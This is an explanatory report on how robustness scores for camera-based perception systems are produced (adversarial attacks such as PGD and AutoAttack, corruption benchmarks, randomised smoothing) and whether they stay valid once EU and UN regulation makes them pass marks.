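# Whether certified benchmark scores stay valid once they become regulatory targets

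## Certified scores and how they become legal requirements

A perception system is software that uses sensor data, such as camera images, to identify things like pedestrians, stop signs and faces. Most perform well on clear images but worse when rain, glare, blur or a deliberate attack disturbs the input. A robustness score measures how well a system performs under a specified set of these disturbances or attacks. Researchers have long used these scores to compare models. European lawmakers now want to use similar measurements in product regulation.

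Under a hypothetical rule, a carmaker may sell a car only if its camera software finds at least 95 per cent of the pedestrians in a fixed set of test images to which a laboratory has added fog, motion blur, sensor noise and low sun. Before the rule exists, an engineer who sees one system score 96 per cent and another 85 has some reason to expect the first to miss fewer people on a wet evening. Nobody built either system around those four disturbances, so a good result on them probably reflects a more general ability. Once the rule exists, every supplier builds around them, and a score of 96 may mean only that the supplier trained on a lot of artificial fog, even though the images and the scoring method have not changed.

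The engineer uses the score as a measure, but for the supplier it has become a regulatory target, meaning a score that a product must reach to be approved, sold or rated. This report examines whether one score can serve both purposes, and for how long.

### Two meanings of "certified"

Machine-learning researchers and regulators both speak of certified systems, and they mean different things by it. A mathematical certificate is a proof, or a statement with bounded error probability, that no change within a given size alters a model's output on a given input. For a model f, an input x and a limit ε, it states that

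f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any single pixel. Researchers then report "certified accuracy": the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Regulatory certification is a decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a legal or standard requirement.

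A mathematical proof of robustness and a regulator's approval do not imply each other. Suppose a proof holds for changes of up to two grey levels out of 255 in every pixel. It covers all changes within that limit, including those nobody has thought of, and a developer cannot obtain it by studying a list of known attacks. But it gives no assurance about a sticker on a stop sign, which alters a few pixels a lot, or about real fog, which alters nearly all of them by more than two levels. A regulator can base approval on track tests, documents and audits without any proof.

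ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) sets out how to select and apply formal methods that prove robustness properties, and an authority could accept such proofs as evidence that a system meets a legal requirement. Someone would still have to choose the perturbation bound ε and the test images, and once those choices are public, developers can work towards them as they would any other target.

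### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

People usually express the worry about targets with the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which most call Goodhart's law. The wording comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities, and it is much stronger than what Goodhart claimed.

In a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was writing about monetary targeting, the attempt to manage an economy by controlling the quantity of money. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he thought of the remark as a throwaway line. The regularity he meant is a relationship between a quantity that policymakers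 can influence and one that they care about. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that such a relationship can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period when the data were collected.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He wrote in the 1970s that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it ...". He was claiming both that an indicator becomes less trustworthy as more depends on it and that the activity it measures can get worse.

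Applied to the camera rule, Goodhart's observation concerns the correlation across systems between the laboratory score and the rate of missed pedestrians on the road. It implies that this correlation will tend to weaken once suppliers try to raise the score. Campbell's goes further, since it also covers the possibility that engineers might neglect snow and dirty lenses because the rule rewards work on fog. Both describe tendencies, and in Campbell's the pressure grows as the score is used more. Strathern's sentence has no such gradation and, read literally, would make every test useless on the day a regulator adopts it.

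*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is closer to the original formulations. It describes a failure that occurs when people use a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Before that point, optimising the metric may improve the system. If it does, policymakers need to know how much of the original relationship between a particular test's scores and what the test is meant to measure survives, and the answer may well differ between industries.

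### From a general duty to a pass mark

A certified score enters the law through a duty stated in general terms, not as a number. In the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, in force since August 2024), this duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, and AI safety components of the regulated products in Annex I.

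Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong.

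Paragraph 2 leaves measurement methods to be developed later. It tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. This instruction is weak because it sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to use the results. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the level can rise as technology improves. It also compares the future benchmarks to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which makes the benchmarks seem more reliable than they are. An inspector who checks a shop's scale at five weights can trust it at the weights in between, because the mechanism behaves smoothly. But a system used on a street can face an open-ended range of disturbances,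 and good results on four of them are much weaker evidence about a fifth.

Article 15's drafting also makes it harder to produce a single robustness score. Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as one kind of robustness, but Article 15 puts it under cybersecurity, and the Commission has requested separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity. A camera's results in fog and its results under attack could therefore end up in different documents with different tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines how hard these provisions will be to implement in light of machine-learning research, partly to inform the benchmarks that paragraph 2 foresees. Under the later *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a high-risk system that meets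 the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Products within the Cyber Resilience Act's scope may thus meet the requirement on adversarial examples through a general cybersecurity assessment.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes some of the steps between the duty and the sale of a product. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft a standard, which can set test methods and may also set thresholds. The Commission then reviews the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Once the reference is published, the text is a harmonised standard, and a provider who complies with it is presumed to conform to the law. The provider tests the system, completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark,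 and may then sell the system throughout the EU.

It is unclear where in this sequence a pass mark would appear. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) places the draft robustness standard in a set of "high-level horizontal requirements" for AI of every kind. A standard that general is unlikely to set a detection rate for pedestrians in fog. Such a figure would have to come from a later standard for one sector, from "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing, or from the provider's own risk analysis. Providers that set their own figures will have some freedom to choose thresholds they already meet.

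### Presumption of conformity, and who does the assessing

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have strong reasons to use them. Under Article 40 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* reproduces, systems that conform to a published harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the corresponding requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission explains that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product's conformity has to disprove it. A provider who does not follow the standard may still comply with the law but has to show this without the presumption.

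For the invented camera rule, this would mean that a score of 96 on the listed disturbances establishes compliance unless an authority can show otherwise. The authority would need evidence from outside the test, which takes money and expertise. The phrase "to the extent" limits the presumption, so a standard that covers only fog, blur, noise and low sun supports no presumption about anything else.

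Providers often assess their own systems. Notified bodies, independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess products, are involved only for some systems. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43*, the independent guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* and the Omnibus amendments.

| Type of system | Assessment procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III points 2–8, such as camera systems that help to run road traffic | Provider's internal control | No |
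| Biometrics (Annex III point 1), harmonised standards applied in full | Internal control available | Not required |
| Biometrics, standards missing or applied only in part | Assessment by a notified body | Yes |
| Products in Annex I Section A, such as medical devices | Procedure in the product's own law, with Article 15 as part of it | Depends on that law |
| Products in Annex I Section B, such as vehicles | Product's own law alone | Depends on that law; for vehicles, yes |

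Biometric system providers that fully apply the standard can therefore skip assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers of certain Section A products that contain high-risk AI can also skip third-party assessment if the product's own law allows this for those who follow harmonised standards. They must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company in that position knows the test in advance, runs it and judges the result. This isn't evidence of cheating, but it means that applying the standard that defines success also exempts the company from review by the person most likely to ask an unexpected question.

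### Where the standards stand in late 2026

JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC formed in 2021, is drafting the AI Act standards. Its draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. Serbia's standards body, which is adopting the text unchanged, closed its comment period on 6 January 2026, and its entry shows no citation in the Official Journal. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a secondary summary, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026, including direct publication of a draft after a positive enquiry vote. Even on that schedule, the presumption of conformity comes later, because the Commission begins its review only after publication.

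International standards are further along but have less legal weight. ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing assessment methods. A part on formal methods followed in 2023. The draft part on statistical methods, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, had reached the formal approval stage by June 2026. These documents cover how to choose and carry out an assessment, and their published summaries include no minimum result. Following them does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European bodies can adopt or refer to an international standard, but the Commission has already asked for a new standard on quality management because the existing ISO/IEC text did not match the Act.

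The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15, citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may also keep selling that model without new certification, as long as its design does not change significantly. Some perception systems on sale in 2029 will therefore never have been assessed under Article 15.

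### How far this reaches cars

The camera in the opening example falls almost entirely outside Article 15. Annex I of the Act has two sections, and the EU's vehicle type-approval laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, are in Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products: the rule that classifies this AI as high-risk, a new provision on real-world testing, and a block of amendments and final provisions. The amendments, which have applied since 27 July 2026, require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing certain future rules under the vehicle laws. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, sectoral acts are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but it gives no date for cars.

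The same law moved machinery into Section B, and with it the vision systems of many industrial robots. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those of the AI Act. A robustness standard from JTC 21 could therefore become a practical target in factories where little of the Act itself applies.

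Cars reach the European market through type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national approval authority. A test organisation designated by the authority, known as a technical service, tests representative vehicles or witnesses the manufacturer's tests. If the authority grants approval, the manufacturer may build the type in series and sell it across the EU, with a certificate of conformity for each car. Many of the technical requirements are UN Regulations under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals.

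Some of those regulations do set numerical limits that perception software must in effect meet. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, limits the speed at which a car may hit a stationary vehicle or a crossing pedestrian target in track tests. The limit applies to the whole car, sensors and brakes together, on a dry track in good light. It is the closest rule in force to the invented one, although it includes no list of image disturbances.

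Regulators have taken a different approach to driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes two instruments: a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval, and a Global Technical Regulation open to countries with other systems, such as the United States. A GlobalAutoRegs listing (2026) gives the UN Regulation the provisional number 185. Both instruments are based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a comprehensive safety management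 system as the other main element. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor and report on it after deployment.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, notes that the text avoids "a single, bright-line performance metric". This removes the easiest target, but manufacturers still have to persuade an assessor and can learn to target the scenarios and forms of argument that succeed. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. Parties to the 1958 agreement have six months from notification to object to a new regulation, so the type-approval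 text binds no manufacturer before the end of 2026.

### What binds now and what is still expected

As of October 2026, the AI Act sets no numerical robustness threshold for any perception system. The robustness duty in Article 15 does not yet apply, and the standard that might specify tests still has no legal effect. Vehicle law sets binding limits on what a car does in specified manoeuvres, and it will soon have a demanding requirement for argument and evidence about automated driving. There is not yet a legal minimum score for a camera's performance under listed disturbances or attacks, only an expectation that standards for individual sectors will set one.

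Nobody can yet observe what happens to such a score after a regulator adopts it, so most of the argument about AI is a forecast from other fields, namely schools, crash tests, vehicle emissions, the fire testing of building materials and biometric security. Those fields could make the problem look either milder or worse than it will be for AI. Training can fit a model to a known test in days, whereas a carmaker needs years to redesign a body shell, so the failure Goodhart described, in which a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target, may happen faster. But a laboratory can generate a new set of disturbed images far more cheaply than it can crash another car, and a regulator who did so regularly would make it much harder for suppliers to fit their models to the test.

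## How a robustness score for a perception system is produced

The hypothetical camera rule requires a score of 95 per cent under fog, blur, noise and low sun. To produce that score, an engineer would need to know how thick the fog should be and whether good results in light fog can offset failures in thick fog. Every robustness score depends on decisions of this kind. Researchers produce these scores by searching for a harmful change to each image, applying a fixed list of disturbances, or proving that no change of a given size alters the system's answer.

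Most published scores are for image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. Driving software also has to locate vehicles, follow lanes and interpret lidar. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on all of these tasks. To score them, a laboratory must first define a correct answer, such as how far a predicted box may be from the real pedestrian. Searches and fixed lists can then be applied fairly directly, but proofs are harder to apply.

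### Searching for an attack

An attack-based score begins with a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows and may change. For a single image, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all altered images within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the attacker's budget. Researchers usually measure that distance with an l_p norm. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image (a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue). The l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget is l_∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

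Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Testing every change is infeasible. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each can move up to eight levels in either direction, there are up to 17^3,072 possible versions of the image. Laboratories therefore search for one change per image that makes the model mislabel it, usually using the model's gradient.

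Developers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that rises as its answers get worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering that value would make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and, whenever a step leaves the permitted set, moves the image back to the nearest point inside it:

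x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))),

where Π stands for that correction. If the model gives a wrong label to an image within the budget, the image counts as a failure.

When the search finds nothing, the model may be robust on that image or the search may have been poor. Croce and Hein trace many poor searches to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so the search has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the model's outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

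Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR makes the same kind of search with a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target labels.
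- Square Attack ignores gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

The first three are white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, and Square Attack is a black-box attack, which uses only the outputs. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein had not adapted the attacks to any of these models, so the original researchers had overestimated their models' robustness by using weaker attacks.

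Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 1,000 images. The model labels 900 correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. A first attack finds changes that make the model mislabel 200 of those 900. The laboratory runs a second attack on the remaining 700, and the model still labels 550 correctly, so the laboratory reports a robust accuracy of 55 per cent. A third attack could lower this score but not raise it, because images on which an earlier attack succeeded still count as failures. The reported score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 55 per cent.

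In a small real example from the documentation for RobustBench's software, a model labels 46 of 50 test images correctly, an accuracy of 92 per cent. A basic PGD attack reduces accuracy to 58 per cent. Another attack, APGD-CE, causes the model to mislabel 19 of those 46 images, reducing accuracy to 54 per cent.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at fixed perturbation budgets. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation independently of the model's developers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for entry. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, it must give the same output each time it sees the same image, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while producing its answer. Models that break these conditions often make standard attacks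 fail without being much more robust. The maintainers acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded designs appear. A regulator who copied the conditions would be keeping products off the market because they are hard to test, which may be sensible but is a much bigger step than keeping them off a leaderboard.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that qualify. One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attacks failed, since white-box attacks use more information about the model and should do at least as well. The software flags evaluations that look unreliable, and the maintainers encourage outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy under any attack as the model's "best known"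 robust accuracy.

In April 2026 the highest best-known score on RobustBench's main list was 73.71 per cent, for a model with a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. The list uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and allows l_∞ changes of up to 8/255. The leading model dates from 2024, and its developers trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The second-place model scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28 per cent, but an adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. An ordinary model with no defence scores 94.78 per cent on clean images and 0.0 under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench's leading score that month was 42.66 per cent.

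### Applying a fixed list of corruptions

Fog is not trying to fool anyone, so a search for the worst possible change may be the wrong test for it. The camera rule is closer to a corruption benchmark. The best known of these, ImageNet-C, comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways:

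- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the image set. The fog corruption lays a computer-generated texture over the photograph, with a different texture for each image.

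The laboratory measures the model's error rate on each of the 75 versions and then has to combine the results. Croce and colleagues simply average the accuracy over types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich first divide the model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

where E_{s,c} is the error rate on corruption c at severity s. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7. The division adjusts for the fact that fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does.

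The two averages can disagree about which model is better. For example, if AlexNet has error rates of 40 and 80 per cent on two corruptions, model A has 20 and 60, and model B has 30 and 48, then model B has the lower plain average (39 to 40), but model A has the lower mCE after scaling (62.5 to 67.5). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both averages and notes that research groups have also used slightly different image-processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model different scores on what looks like the same test.

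Relative mCE subtracts each model's errors on clean images before comparing models, so it measures only how much each model gets worse on damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE improved substantially from AlexNet to ResNet, while relative mCE got slightly worse. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged images mostly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. I think a regulator could defend either number, because people on the road care about the total number of misses in fog, while the relative figure shows whether engineers have got better at handling fog.

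A corruption score is an average, so good results can hide bad ones. A system that detects 99, 99, 98, 95 and 60 per cent of pedestrians at five increasing densities of fog averages just over 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights every type equally. They discourage researchers from training on its 15 corruptions, because they want to measure how models handle unfamiliar ones, and ask anyone who does train on them to say so clearly. This is a convention among researchers, and a score does not show whether a developer followed it.

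### Proving that no small change matters

A mathematical certificate replaces the search with a proof. Some methods calculate the worst change exactly, or track how far the values in each layer of the network could move. These methods have no sampling error, but they scale poorly and often restrict the network's design. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for its standard form.

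The method begins with an ordinary classifier f. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image and asks f for a label, many times over. A new "smoothed" classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this top label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every change whose l_2 length is less than

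r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius r is about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who alters the image only shifts the centre of a wide cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary between two labels at right angles to the shift, and a shift of length d reduces the top label's share to

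Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example this share falls to one half when d reaches 0.64. Beyond that distance the other label could win.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each value when the change is spread across a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which here run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes them all by the same amount, each moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half a grey level. The same radius would also allow the attacker to change a single value by about 163 grey levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each.

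In practice p_A is not known exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit for p_A, then set p_B to one minus that limit. If the limit was one half or less, the procedure issued no certificate. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1 per cent per image. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so they certified a sample of 500, or about 15 hours of computing.

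The table gives the best certified accuracy they reported at each radius, with the clean accuracy of the model that achieved it.

| l_2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, which is why clean accuracy falls down the table.

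Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. For a given model, test set and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified score and the score under attack. The two scores can be very close. One model on RobustBench, certified by a different method, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and scores 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 44.73 per cent, less than half that of the leading model.

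The guarantee from smoothing applies to g, so a car that runs only f does not have it. Running g means classifying many noisy copies of every frame. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction on their 2019 hardware, and g returned no label for 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1 per cent. A certificate also shows only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Testers can identify such cases in a laboratory because they know the correct labels, which are not available on the road.

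### A statistical verdict on a whole model

Regulators approve products rather than single images, and may want a statement about images outside the test set. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for this and presents it as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The procedure defines a model's adversarial risk as the probability that the model labels an image correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. The laboratory chooses a maximum acceptable risk α and a maximum probability ζ of declaring an unsafe model safe.

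The procedure is a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe. The laboratory attacks a set of images that the developer did not use for training, and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing this few or fewer successful attacks if the true risk were above α. It repeats this for different attack settings, such as the number of steps, and keeps the highest p-value, which is the least favourable to the model. Because a full search would take too long, an optimisation algorithm chooses which settings to try. If the highest p-value found is small enough, the laboratory declares the model safe.

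Feng and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 ImageNet images with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. By their formula, a model passes only if the worst setting makes it lose correct answers on no more than roughly 80 of the 1,000 images. The limit is below 100 to allow for chance in which images were drawn. The model in the earlier example, which lost 350 correct answers, would clearly fail.

A "safe" verdict holds only for one named attack, one norm, one budget and a finite set of attack settings that the laboratory chose in advance. It is also valid only if the test images are independent random draws from the same population as the images the system will meet in use. For a car, that would require a random sample of everything its camera will ever see, and nobody has such a sample. The guarantee would not cover a better attack published later. "Certification" in the paper's title therefore means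 something much weaker than it does in randomised smoothing, where the guarantee covers every attack within the radius.

Under this definition of risk, only images that the model first labels correctly can add to its risk. A model that is right on 5 per cent of clean images therefore has a risk of at most 5 per cent and meets the 10 per cent limit, so a regulator would have to set a separate minimum for clean accuracy. The procedure also doesn't limit how often it fails a safe model. Feng and colleagues accept this bias as reasonable for a first step, though suppliers might disagree.

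### What a regulator would have to fix

A legal minimum such as "70 per cent robust accuracy" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the data, the set of attacks or corruptions, the budget, and how much computing the tester may use. Published results show how much each choice can change a score. The figures below are all robust accuracies on CIFAR data under l_∞ attacks. The first row compares the leading models on two datasets, and each other row covers a single model.

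| Choice | First setting | Second setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10: 73.71% | CIFAR-100: 42.66% | RobustBench |
| Attack set | AutoAttack: 71.28% | With an added attack transferred from a related model: 64.20% | RobustBench |
| Budget | 4/255: 47.97% | 8/255: 9.92% | Croce and Hein |
| Computing | Square Attack run once: 18.50% | Run 30 times: 7.40% | Croce and colleagues |

With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone puts a margin of about three percentage points on either side of a score of 55, so a supplier close to the pass mark could pass or fail by chance. Computing power directly limits certificate-based scores. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, randomised smoothing cannot certify a radius much above four times σ at the usual confidence level.

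The regulator also has to choose the pass mark, which is hard to base on the best current models because their scores keep rising. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, no model published by the end of 2019 reaches 60 per cent, but 33 of the models on the April 2026 list do. A 60 per cent mark, which looked unattainable in 2019, would exclude few serious entrants now. The 95 per cent mark in the invented camera rule would exclude every model on the list, and only two of them exceed 95 per cent even on clean images.

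## What makes a score valid, and how inflation is detected

A regulator who has chosen the images, the fog program and the pass mark still has to explain why a score of 96 per cent justifies selling the car. The explanation has to give reason to expect that a car that finds more pedestrians in the laboratory will miss fewer on the road. Psychologists and educational researchers have studied how to justify such inferences since the 1950s, because they also test for qualities that nobody can observe directly. American schools have had test-score targets for decades, so researchers have been able to measure what happens to scores when they become targets.

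The construct is the quality that a tester wants to measure, which in the camera rule is robustness in use. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes a similar definition from the testing standards that three American professional associations publish. By this definition, a test can be called valid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, a score of 96 may be strong evidence that a system copes with artificial fog but weak evidence that it copes with snow.

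### Constructs and the evidence for them

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with the outcome that matters. An employer who gives applicants a block-building test can check the results against their later work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers cases where no single outcome is a good enough standard. For example, a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity may be no more accurate than the test they are used to check. Accident records are also a weak standard for cameras, because accidents are rare, depend on brakes and drivers too, and happen only after the approval decision.

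Cronbach and Meehl proposed collecting many weaker pieces of evidence and seeing whether one explanation fits them all. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. "Nomological network" is Cronbach and Meehl's term for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable facts.

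People can't jointly validate a test if they have different networks in mind. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, one could conclude from the same evidence that a test works and the other that it doesn't. A supplier and an authority would have the same trouble if the supplier took robustness to mean coping with weather and the authority also counted resistance to deliberate attacks.

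Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, not simply declare it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36 per cent, which puts the true share between 36 and 84 per cent. A similar calculation for a fog score would depend heavily on whether "robustness" includes accuracy on clean images.

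The same paper contains an early version of the worry about targets. It cites the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. A test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but it is a poor measure if only the score improves. Researchers now use the term score inflation when scores rise more than the quality people take them to measure. Gulliksen's distinction implies that inflation can be detected by looking for improvement somewhere other than on the coached test.

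### Tests that are too narrow or too easy

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the scores. It can make a test harder, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail. It can also make a test easier, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

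The camera rule has both faults from the start. It omits snow and dirty lenses, and it uses computer-generated fog with a texture that a network could learn to filter out. These faults barely distort comparisons between suppliers until the rule gives suppliers a reason to train on that texture and neglect snow.

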